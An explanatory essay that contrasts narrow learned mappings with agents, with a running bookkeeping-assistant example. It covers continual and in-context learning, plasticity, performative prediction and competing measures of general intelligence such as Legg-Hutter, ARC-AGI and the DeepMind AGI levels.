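# What separates a general agent from a narrow learned mapping, and why choosing actions and continual learning matter

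## What learned mappings, agents and general intelligence are

A learned mapping is a function from inputs to outputs that a computer fits to examples and then keeps fixed. For example, a spam filter takes in an email and labels it "spam" or "not spam". An agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions, which affect what it observes next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a system competent across most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do, though definitions differ. A narrow system is competent in only one domain or task.

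Whether a system acts, how wide its competence is and whether it changes with experience are separate questions. A thermostat acts, because it reads the temperature, switches the heating and reads the temperature again, but its competence is extremely narrow.

### Fitting a function to examples

Suppose a small firm wants a computer to do some of its bookkeeping, starting with assigning each photo of a receipt to an expense category such as "travel" or "stationery". Nobody knows how to write rules that turn pixels into categories, so the firm collects receipts that its bookkeeper has already labelled, and a computer searches for a function that reproduces the labels. This is called supervised learning. *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on what AI implies for cognitive science, treats it as the central learning paradigm of modern AI.

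*Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) has a compact formal statement. There is a set of samples (x, y) from a fixed but unknown probability distribution P(x, y), and the task is to learn a function f(x, w) ≈ y that also holds for new samples from P. Here x is the photo, y is the category, and w stands for the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Training looks for weights that make the average error on the n examples small:

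minimise over w: (1/n) × Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ)

L is the penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer. For labels, the network commonly outputs a probability for each category, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. If the network gives "travel" a probability of 0.5 on a train ticket, the penalty is 0.69. If adjusting the weights raises that probability to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.11. Back-propagation calculates, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the average penalty. Gradient descent then moves each weight a little in that direction, and the two steps repeat many times. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, cites the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current boom, which had 60 million weights and learned from roughly a million labelled pictures in about a thousand categories.

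The goal is a low error rate on new receipts. A lookup table that memorised the training receipts would score perfectly on them and be useless on the next one. Suppose the firm has 1,000 labelled receipts, trains on 800 and keeps 200 back. The network gets 8 of the 800 wrong (1%) and 14 of the 200 (7%). The firm should expect an error rate of about 7% on next month's receipts, but only if they come from the same distribution P. If the firm opens an office in Japan, it will be applying the same function to different kinds of receipts. Marcus makes the general point that these networks do well when the test data resemble the training data, so that new answers can fall between old ones.

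### Ng's A-to-B description

For some years this fairly described nearly all the AI that made money. In 2016 Andrew Ng, then head of AI at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave a rule of thumb, quoted by Marcus, that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. In a talk covered by Synced (2017), Ng said that supervised learning produced most of AI's economic value by working out "a relatively simple A to B mapping", such as from an email to a spam verdict or from an audio clip to a transcript. *WSJ CIO Dinner on AI* (2017), a listener's notes from a dinner earlier that year, gives the shortest version (photo in, "cat" out). It also records the remark that some jobs, such as that of a guard watching a bank of screens, break up into one-second tasks.

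Ng was describing where the value lay at the time. In *Nuts and Bolts of Applying Deep Learning*, a talk from about the same period, he credited almost all of industry's gains to three families of network: densely connected networks, sequence networks and image networks. He put reinforcement learning, the main method for training systems to act, in a fourth category called "other", which he said might be the future of AI.

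*Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) explains why learned mappings suit so many useful tasks, and its explanation has more to do with the tasks than with the networks. Mathematicians had known for decades that neural networks could represent almost any relation between inputs and outputs. Researchers then found that a class of practical problems, including object recognition, could be solved by functions simple enough to store compactly and evaluate quickly, without reasoning, and they now had enough data and computing power to estimate those functions.

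Two things have changed since. One is that a developer often no longer fits a new function for each new task. Ng (2023), in *The Near Future of AI*, compared the two ways of building a system that rates restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The older way took perhaps a month to collect data, a few months to train a model and a few more to deploy it, so six to twelve months in all. With a large language model the developer writes an instruction in minutes or hours and deploys the result in hours or days. Ng wrote such a program on stage, in a few lines of code, and it judged a sample sentence within seconds. The task is still A to B. But a single function, fitted beforehand to a great deal of text, now does the review-rating and can route emails too. (Ng still put the commercial value of supervised learning well above that of generative AI in 2023.)

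The other change is that people now use the same kind of model to act.

### The agent loop

Suppose the firm wants an assistant to keep the books and reconcile the bank account by the end of the month. The assistant sees a payment of £1,240 to a printing company, but the invoice on file is for £1,420. It could match the payment to the invoice and move on, search the mailbox, write to the company or ask the human bookkeeper. What it sees next depends on which it does. If it searches the mailbox, it finds a credit note for £180, and the account balances. If it just matches the payment, the ledger shows £180 still owing, and two weeks later somebody may pay it.

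In the usual notation, at step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ, and the environment responds with a new observation oₜ₊₁ and sometimes a reward rₜ₊₁. The **environment** is everything outside the agent that responds to its actions. Here that takes in the bank feed, the ledger, the mailbox, the printer and the bookkeeper. The **history** is the sequence of actions and observations so far:

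hₜ = o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ

The **policy** is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, π(a | hₜ). When the assistant first sees the mismatch, its policy might put 0.7 on searching the mailbox, 0.2 on asking the bookkeeper and 0.1 on matching the payment anyway. Once the credit note is part of the history, the same policy might put 0.95 on posting the credit note and the payment together. The change in behaviour comes entirely from the change in history.

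The **reward** is a number that scores how well things are going, such as +1 if the account reconciles at month end and −1 for every bill paid twice. It carries less information than a label, which gives the right answer for a particular receipt. A −1 in the third week doesn't show which of several hundred earlier actions caused the double payment. Reinforcement learning trains a policy from the rewards that its own actions produce. Imitation learning uses no rewards and trains the policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, such as the bookkeeper's past entries. An agent may receive rewards only during training.

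The receipt classifier's answer for one photo has no effect on the next photo it receives, whereas the assistant's mistakes and successes affect what it observes later.

In formal work on agents, a policy is a function from histories to probabilities of actions. Marcus describes DeepMind's Atari-playing system, a well-known early success of reinforcement learning with neural networks, as having learned mappings from pixels to joystick positions. So a learned mapping can be part of an agent, which also includes the loop that sends the mapping's outputs to an environment and returns the results.

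### Where the term AGI came from

The goal of building a generally intelligent machine is older than the term for it. *Ten Years after ImageNet* quotes Alan Turing as saying in 1947 that "what we want is a machine that can learn from experience", and suggesting that a machine could do this by altering its own instructions. The founders of the field in the 1950s expected machines to match people's abilities in general. By the 1990s, after several rounds of failed predictions, most researchers had turned to separate problems with results they could check, such as speech recognition and product recommendation, and this work succeeded commercially.

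Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 while discussing the implications of fully automated military production and operations. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel reintroduced and popularized it around 2002. The term contrasts with narrow AI, which is competent only within a well-defined task. An AGI would carry knowledge from one domain to another and solve unfamiliar problems without being reprogrammed for each one. "Strong AI" is an older near-synonym, but some authors reserve it for conscious machines.

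A system can be an agent and still be narrow. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is an agent by any ordinary definition because it chooses a move, sees the reply and chooses again, but it is also a standard example of narrow AI. Some theorists define intelligence in terms of agency. Marcus Hutter, who proposed a mathematical model of an ideal general agent in 2000, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Others define it by how many human tasks a system can do, and the same system can get different results under these competing measures.

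### Why a language model blurs the contrast

A language model starts out as a simple learned mapping. The input x is some text, and the output y is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training works as it does for the receipt classifier, by lowering the average penalty, here over an enormous number of pairs. Nobody has to label the pairs, because the text already contains the next token. To write a paragraph, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

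The model can also run inside a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, carries out its actions and stores its notes. For the bookkeeping job, the harness first assembles a text with the firm's instructions, a list of the available tools and the bank line for £1,240. This text is the model's context, the data available to it while it produces its output. The model continues the text with a request to search the mailbox for the printer's name. The harness recognises the request, runs the search, adds the credit note to the text and runs the model again.

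The system now has every part of the agent loop. The history is the text in the context, the environment is whatever the harness can reach, and the policy is the model's probabilities over continuations. The weights are the same as when the model only completed text.

The same weights that do bookkeeping can also draft a contract or fix a program when given different instructions and tools. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests systems of this kind on assignments from 89 professional roles, in fields from finance to healthcare, with 19 simulated applications to work in. The systems fail many of the assignments, but one system can at least be given all of them, which would make no sense with a spam filter. "Narrow learned mapping" is therefore a poor description of what such a model does in use, although it describes how the model began.

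Next-token prediction is also only the first stage of training. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, developers often then adjust the weights with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for responses that people prefer. All of this happens before release, after which the weights are frozen. Telling the model in a chat that it did well doesn't change them.

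### The two places where learning can be kept

If the weights are frozen, then anything the assistant learns on the job has to go somewhere else. *Continual Learning Exam* covers both possibilities with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ (theta) is the model's weights, written w above, and s is stored state outside the weights, such as notes, memories and saved procedures. The experience e is the information available to the learner at that stage, such as a record of its tool calls and their results, or a correction from a person. The update rule U turns the old pair (θ, s) into the new one.

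Suppose the assistant has learned from a confusing episode that the printer always sends its credit notes a day after the invoice. The firm could have the model retrained on the record of that episode, which would change θ. Or the harness could save the note "check for a credit note before matching this supplier's payments" and show it to the model whenever the supplier's name comes up. That changes only s, and with frozen weights the formula reduces to (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). U has a subscript because a learner can also change how it learns. For example, if the assistant saved a better procedure for deciding which episodes deserve a note, its later updates would run differently.

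**In-context learning** means that a model gets better at a task by using information in its context, without any change to its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated it on a broad scale in 2020. A model shown five receipts with a firm's own account codes next to them can often give the right code for a sixth, though no one trained it on those codes. The improvement lasts beyond the session only if something stores the examples in s and brings them back into a later context. According to Transformer, chat assistants that seem to remember their users do this by keeping information from past chats in a separate database.

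**Continual learning** is gaining new abilities from a stream of experience while keeping the useful old ones. An assistant that learned the printer's habits but forgot how to handle sales tax would not qualify. Such losses are a known risk of changing the weights, and are called catastrophic forgetting. Writers differ on how much the term "continual learning" covers. Transformer counts only changes to the weights as learning, and so concludes that today's language models cannot learn continually. *Continual Learning Exam* counts lasting changes to θ, to s or to both, if they are meant to improve later work. Under that broader definition, an assistant with frozen weights and a well-kept notebook can be a continual learner.

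The ledger also persists from month to month, and the assistant fills it with its own entries, but unlike the notebook, it is part of the environment. A full ledger lets the assistant continue from where it stopped in June, but doesn't necessarily make it any better at doing July's books.

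## How to tell a fixed mapping from a learning agent

In the standard mathematics, every agent is a mapping from inputs to outputs, so the common objection that a system is "only a mapping" doesn't show that it isn't an agent. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as a function λ (lambda) from histories to probabilities over actions, which makes it the same thing as a policy. Under this definition, even an assistant that codes receipts badly in January and well in June is one unchanging function, which gives better actions for June's longer histories.

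The definition also includes trivial systems. A program that ignores its input and always answers "travel" is a function from histories to actions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that every environment also becomes an agent if you swap the sets of actions and observations. A useful test therefore has to check something other than whether the system is a function.

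### Three questions that separate cases

These three do better:

- Do the system's outputs change its later inputs?
- Does past experience change its later behaviour, and for how long?
- Does its competence cover one domain or many?

The questions about inputs and experience have precise versions. **Empowerment** measures how much a system's actions can influence what it observes later. **Plasticity**, in the sense that Abel and colleagues give it, measures how much observations influence the system's actions. (Elsewhere in machine learning the word usually means a network's remaining ability to learn new things.) Their definition is:

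plasticity = max over environments of I(observations a to b → actions c to d)

I is a directed form of information, measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. For each action from c to d, it measures how much the observations from a to b reduce uncertainty about that action, given what came earlier. The maximum is taken over the set of environments the analyst cares about, which can contain just one.

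Suppose the receipt classifier from the previous section has two equally likely categories and receipts arrive independently. Each receipt determines its own label, so the influence of ten receipts on their own labels is 10 bits. The influence of receipts 1 to 10 on labels 11 to 20 is zero.

Suppose a language model first reads ten receipts that a firm has already coded. The firm codes all train tickets to either account 410 or account 620, with equal probability, and the model follows whichever convention it finds. If receipts 11 to 20 are all train tickets, the influence of the first ten receipts on the next ten codes is 1 bit, because the code for receipt 11 reveals the convention and the other nine codes add nothing. If the user opens a new chat after receipt 10 and nothing has stored the examples, the influence falls to zero. Measuring influence over different windows therefore shows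 how long the examples affect the model's output.

To check whether a system's past affects its output, a tester can give it the same present input after two different pasts and see whether the outputs differ. This doesn't require calculating information in bits.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. But by their measure, every agent in a fully deterministic environment has zero plasticity, because its actions fully determine its observations. Even a robot that learns its way around a maze with fixed walls would score zero. Abel and colleagues accept this and suggest variants that measure how observations influence the agent's memory or internal state.

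It also proves that the two quantities trade off against each other over the same stretch of time. In its example, a mouse moves along a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss sets the light, so the mouse receives the most new information. At the other end, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse has the most influence but learns nothing new from the light.

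### Settling on a behaviour, or never settling

The 2023 paper asks what it would mean for an agent never to stop learning. It builds the answer in four steps.

1. Choose a **basis**, which is any non-empty set of agents. Think of its members as fixed behaviours.
2. Choose a **learning rule**, σ (sigma), which picks one member of the basis for each history.
3. Check whether some learning rule over the basis reproduces the agent's behaviour in every history that can occur. If so, the basis "generates" the agent, and we can describe the agent as searching through the basis.
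4. Ask whether the search can end. If there is a possible history after which the agent acts like one particular member forever, it sometimes "reaches" the basis. If there is no such history, it is a **continual learning agent** relative to that basis.

A neural network is the natural example. Each member of the basis is the network with one setting of its weights, and the learning rule is gradient descent. When training ends, the agent has settled on one member.

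Abel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated grid world that has ten hidden versions, each with its own best policy. The world switches to another version about once in a thousand steps, at random. They ran two forms of Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. One kept correcting its estimates by the same fraction (0.1), while the other shrank its corrections towards zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the one that kept correcting earned more reward. They call this unsurprising because no fixed policy can suit all ten versions. They define a continual reinforcement learning problem as one in which none of the best agents ever stops learning.

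### Why "it has stopped learning" needs a basis

Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that, for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. So there are infinitely many ways to interpret any agent as searching.

The program that always answers "travel" illustrates how the proof constructs the bases. Suppose behaviour A answers "travel" on even-numbered steps and "stationery" on odd-numbered ones, and behaviour B does the reverse. Neither is the original program, but using A on even steps and B on odd steps reproduces it, because the answer is then always "travel". The program never settles on A or B, so relative to this basis it is a continual learner. The same construction works with three behaviours that each answer "travel" on a different one of every three steps, or with any larger number.

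The trick also works in reverse. If the basis includes a lifelong learner as a single member, that learner matches a member from its first step, so relative to that basis it has settled before learning anything.

The claim that an agent has stopped learning is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which behaviours count as fixed. The paper argues that this dependence doesn't make its definition empty, and conjectures that any definition of learning or convergence needs a similar reference point. It also notes that engineering limits narrow the choice, because a developer picks a network of a feasible size and a training method that can run on it.

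The "travel" program looks like a cheat because it switches between A and B based only on the step number, never on an observation. Requiring some plasticity, meaning some influence from observations, rules out a system that always gives the same answer, because it has zero plasticity in every environment. A basis is still needed in harder cases, where observations do influence behaviour but people disagree about whether that influence amounts to learning.

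Testing also has a limit. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, environment and basis, whether the agent ever reaches the basis. A finite trial can show that a system's behaviour has changed, but it can't show in general that the behaviour will never change again.

### A language model with frozen weights

Abel and colleagues mention in-context learning only as a topic for future work, so applying their theorem to a frozen language model is an inference from their definitions.

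If the basis contains the model under every possible setting of its weights, and each member can respond to all the text in its context, then the released model is one member. Its weights were fixed when training ended, so nothing a user types will change it into another.

Suppose instead that each member of the basis is a fixed scheme for coding receipts, such as "code train tickets as 410, whatever came before". The model behaves like different schemes depending on which firm's examples are in its context. Relative to this basis, the model is switching, which is what the paper means by learning. The switching may continue indefinitely if, for example, a firm revises its codes every quarter and the revisions keep reaching the context.

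Both descriptions are correct, but they suit different purposes. An auditor needs the basis of weight settings to tell whether the weights tested in March are still running in June, while a bookkeeper needs the basis of coding schemes to tell whether June's receipts will get the same codes as March's.

The literature on in-context learning contains a similar pair of descriptions. *When Context Sticks* (2026) credits the GPT-3 work with describing training as an outer loop of learning and in-context learning as an inner loop. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) analyses the transformer block, the repeated unit in most language models. It shows that running the block with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context after a small, structured change to some of its weights. The changed weights are not saved, and the equivalence holds only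 while the context is present. Even so, a model learning in context can be described equally exactly as having fixed weights or as having weights that change.

So for many purposes, how long a change lasts is more informative than where it occurs. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) sets a demanding standard for evidence of continual reinforcement learning. The agent has to learn throughout one uninterrupted lifetime, with no outside signal of where one task ends and another begins, and no resets that erase the consequences of its actions. A chat model that keeps nothing from one session to the next would fall well short of this standard.

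Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system counts as an agent depends on four choices: where we draw its boundary, what we count as the source of its actions, which goals we count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour we count as adaptation. For example, we could describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as having that temperature as its goal. They also note that a fixed policy responds to each new input, but always in the same way to the same input, so it can count as adaptive or not depending on which changes we include.

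Where we draw the system's boundary matters most for a language model in a harness that includes a notebook. If the boundary contains only the model's weights, the system is a fixed function that reads the notebook as part of its environment, but if it also contains the harness, the notebook is inside and a new note changes the system.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It proposes instead to sort systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, with genuine agency possible only in the highest. The objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single list of the world's agents, but much less of a problem for the three questions. Whether a coding assistant changed between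 March and June is an objective fact once we say whether its notes are part of it, just as a train's speed is objective once we say what it is relative to.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A system can also change its later inputs even if its developer built it as a plain mapping. Suppose a video platform trains a model to predict from a visitor's record the probability that the visitor will click on a given video. This is supervised learning, like the receipt classifier. But if the model predicts a click, the platform displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely.

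*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this influence of a prediction on its own target **performativity**. It can also make the prediction wrong. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

Performative prediction replaces the fixed distribution P of supervised learning with D(θ), the distribution that results when someone deploys the model with weights θ. Suppose 20% of visitors would click on the video without any promotion, and each percentage point of predicted interest adds half a point through better placement:

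actual rate = 0.20 + 0.5 × predicted rate

The platform first predicts 10% and observes 25%. It retrains on that result, predicts 25% and observes 32.5%. In the next round it observes 36.25%, and the figures approach 40%, where the prediction matches the observed rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a point performatively stable. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach one if the model affects the data weakly enough and the loss function is sufficiently well behaved; otherwise, it may never settle. At 40%, the platform has no reason in its own data to revise the model, even though the placement causes half of the clicks.

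There are now two ways to lower the error. If φ (phi) stands for the weights of the current model and θ for those of its replacement, then:

error of θ after deployment = error of θ on today's data, D(φ) + (error of θ on D(θ) − error of θ on D(φ))

In this account, "learning" means reducing the error on today's data, and "steering", which the bracket measures, is the change in error that comes from moving the data. Suppose a new model would be wrong on 10% of today's visitors but is wrong on only 7% after its release, because its recommendations have made people more predictable. Steering accounts for the 3-point drop. A developer who tries several versions live and keeps the one with the lowest error may be selecting for steering without intending to.

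Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, treat such a recommender as an agent whose repeated suggestions change its users' preferences. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the same kind of effect as a distribution shift that follows the deployment of a predictive model. In both accounts, the outputs change later inputs. It remains open whether to call a prediction an action when nobody trained the model to weigh the prediction's later effects.

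This can happen even to the receipt classifier. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* observes that people try to manipulate a classifier's output once it matters to them. If the firm reimburses "travel" faster than anything else, some employees will learn how to get their receipts classified as travel.

### Seven cases

The table applies the three questions to systems in ordinary use, after training. "Disputed" means the answer depends on a choice that people make differently.

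| System | Do outputs change later inputs? | Does experience change later behaviour, and for how long? | One domain or many? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifier | No, unless people adapt to its labels | No, until someone retrains it | One |
| AlphaGo | Yes, each move shapes the next position | Within a game, through the board; nothing carries over to the next game | One |
| 2015 Atari agent | Yes, through the game | Only through recent screens once training stops | Disputed: one game per network, many for the method |
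| Gato | Yes, through games, robots and conversations | Briefly, through its context | Many, though the count is disputed |
| Chat model | Yes, through the user's replies | Within the conversation; disputed whether this is learning | Many |
| Coding agent that keeps notes | Yes, through files and test results | For as long as the notes last; disputed whether this is learning | Many |
| Recommender | Yes; disputed whether it acts | Usually through retraining, on data it helped to shape | One |

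AlphaGo shows that a system can perform very well without learning while in use. Behdin and colleagues list it with programs for backgammon, the video game Dota 2 and simulated car racing as landmark systems that trained extensively beforehand and then kept a fixed policy. The time between retrainings can be short, however, since some deployed systems now update within hours.

Whether DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent is general or narrow depends on what we count as the system. DeepMind used the same training method for all the games but trained a separate network for each. The method is fairly general, but the network trained on Pong is narrow because it can only play Pong.

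*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single network that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks. With the same weights, Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. To run it on a game, DeepMind's software puts a demonstration into the context and then runs the usual agent loop, with screens as observations and button presses as actions.

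Gato's training was entirely supervised. The model learned to predict text and to copy recorded actions, most of them from specialist reinforcement learning agents. The team found it effective to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert's return. Gato's training therefore makes it as much a fitted mapping as the receipt classifier, and it is an agent because of the loop it runs in.

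On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the task's expert scores 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, though the specialists that supplied its data still did better. However, 254 of the 604 tasks come from DM Lab, a single family of simulated 3D environments, so Gato seems much broader when measured by the number of tasks than by the number of task families.

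Gato also had little capacity to adapt. Its context held 1,024 tokens of input, and *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that this limit prevented Gato from learning an unseen task from a few examples. Instead, its weights had to be trained further (fine-tuning). A network can therefore be competent at many tasks and still depend on its developers for almost every new skill.

For the coding agent, the dispute is more about the word "learning" than about the behaviour. *Learning on the Job* (2026) comes close to testing the same system with different pasts. It ran agents with frozen weights through repeated trials of 97 tasks, in one condition without memory and two with it. On the first trial, when the memories were empty, the three conditions solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. Over later trials, the agent without memory performed about the same. The agents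 with memory did better, especially when a failure led to a verified rule that they could store and retrieve. Because the trials repeated the same tasks, this is good evidence that experience changed later behaviour, but weak evidence that the memory would help with an unfamiliar task.

It is easier to show that such agents are broad. *Continual Learning Exam* tested Claude Code and Codex, two products best known for programming, on its professional assignments. The models' weights stayed frozen, but the agents carried stored notes and skills from task to task. The best performer, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments. The paper also distinguishes having a memory from deciding how to use it. According to the paper, people wrote the memory procedures of current systems in advance, and the agents are only beginning to choose which experiences to keep.

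## How to judge whether a system is general

Gato looked broader or narrower depending on how you counted its tasks. Every claim that a system is general has this problem, because someone has to choose the tasks, decide how much each one counts and decide what score is good enough. The main measures of generality make those choices differently. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, much the same ten test scores give a total of 0%, 24%, 57% or 64%, depending on who combines them.

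### Averaging over every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter got round the choice of tasks by including all of them. Their measure, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), turns their informal definition of intelligence (an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments) into a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ over all μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent's policy.
- μ (mu) is one environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate.
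- V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy can expect to earn in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The factor 2^(−K) gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight, which also keeps the infinite sum finite.

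In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are weighted, an agent that keeps count will notice, change its guess and earn more than an agent that doesn't. An agent that learns therefore scores higher on the measure, although the formula has no separate term for learning.

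Suppose there were only two environments, a coin game with a 3-bit program and a month of bookkeeping with a 10-bit program. (Real programs would be far longer.) A gambler earns 0.9 in the coin game and nothing at bookkeeping, while a bookkeeper earns 0.5 in the coin game and 0.8 at bookkeeping. The gambler scores 0.9 × 1/8, or about 0.113, and the bookkeeper scores 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.8 × 1/1,024, or about 0.063. The gambler scores higher because bookkeeping has only 1/128 the weight of the coin game.

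Nobody can compute the real score. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no algorithm can compute K(μ) for every μ. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish.

The score also depends on the "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs, because its programming language determines how long each program is. On a machine with built-in commands for ledgers, the bookkeeping program might take 3 bits and the coin game 10. The bookkeeper would then score about 0.100 and the gambler about 0.001.

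The choice of machine matters little in data compression, since changing it shifts the complexity of a string by no more than a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that it matters much more for the intelligence measure. They gave a very large weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. With weights like these, any computable policy can score as close to the maximum as you like, while Hutter's ideal agent can score close to the minimum. The program that always answers "travel" is a computable policy, so it scores almost the maximum under some version of the measure.

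Nobody would pick that version on purpose, but there was no accepted way to single out a natural reference machine, so Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". Even a sensible choice of machine wouldn't tell you how an agent will do in the few environments you care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that you wouldn't want Hutter's ideal agent to drive your car, because it starts with no knowledge of Earth, although it would do better than Google's driving system at everything unrelated to driving.

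### Counting what the skill cost

*Universal Intelligence* asks whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the adult can do more but the child may learn faster. It leans towards the view that intelligence is adapting as quickly as the problem allows, while solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience.

The length of the test can change which agent scores higher. In another of the paper's examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, earning an average of 0.2 per round, and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900.

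François Chollet made the cost of learning central in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and its experience. In outline:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

"Difficulty of generalising" is roughly how much the test cases differ from anything the system has seen. Suppose two assistants both sort a firm's receipts into expense categories with 95% accuracy, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first needed only a thousandth of the experience to reach the same skill.

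On this view, high skill is weak evidence of generality when training data is unlimited, because a developer can keep collecting examples until nearly every case that will come up resembles one of them. The system may perform very well, but the developer deserves most of the credit, and the system may perform badly if the task changes. A developer can also produce skill through prior knowledge, by writing the answers into the program.

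It is hard to decide what counts as a system's experience when measuring how efficiently it learns. A language model that learns a firm's codes from ten examples was trained before its release on a huge amount of text, probably including many invoices. The model is extremely efficient if only the ten examples count, but it may be very inefficient if all the text counts. A similar problem arises on a smaller scale with people, since a new bookkeeper arrives with years of schooling.

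Chollet designed his test, ARC-AGI, to keep prior knowledge roughly equal across solvers. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use only a small set of "core knowledge" concepts, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and goal-directed movement.

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) describes how a system might pass such a test without doing any abstraction itself. A developer could generate huge numbers of possible grids, pay people to label the transformations, and train a model on the labels. A low score can also understate a model's ability to find rules. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that models did much worse when an engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without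 changing their logic, which suggests that the models had trouble seeing the grid rather than finding the rule.

### Breadth and depth on separate axes

A single score can't distinguish a system that does a few things very well from one that does many things adequately. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind rate systems separately on how many tasks they can do and how well they do them. Todd gives two examples in *Do we already have AGI?*. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is narrow but strong, while OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 is perhaps general but weak.

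The levels of depth compare a system's performance with that of people. "Emerging" AGI is roughly comparable to an unskilled person. "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile. A system at the highest level outperforms everyone.

The comparison group makes a large difference. Most adults couldn't reconcile a company's bank account, so a system that beats them may still be useless to the company. As Todd points out, employers hire people who specialise in the work.

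According to Todd, the 2025 update of the DeepMind paper still rated current systems as "emerging". The rating is low, even though these systems could already answer expert-level science questions, because of the breadth axis. An assistant could be at the 95th percentile for sorting receipts and the 20th for chasing a late payment over several weeks, and getting better at receipts would not make it competent at other tasks. The scheme doesn't provide a fixed list of tasks, so two assessors can agree on every individual result and still disagree about whether the range is wide enough.

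### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
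| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The scores of zero for memory storage matter most for an assistant that is supposed to learn its job. One of the sample questions asks the system to format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week. A model with fixed weights and no saved notes can't do this in a new session. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that developers compensate with very long contexts or searchable databases, but they call these workarounds "capability contortions" and don't accept them as substitutes for memory. They would apparently accept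 a module that keeps adjusting the weights as the system gains experience.

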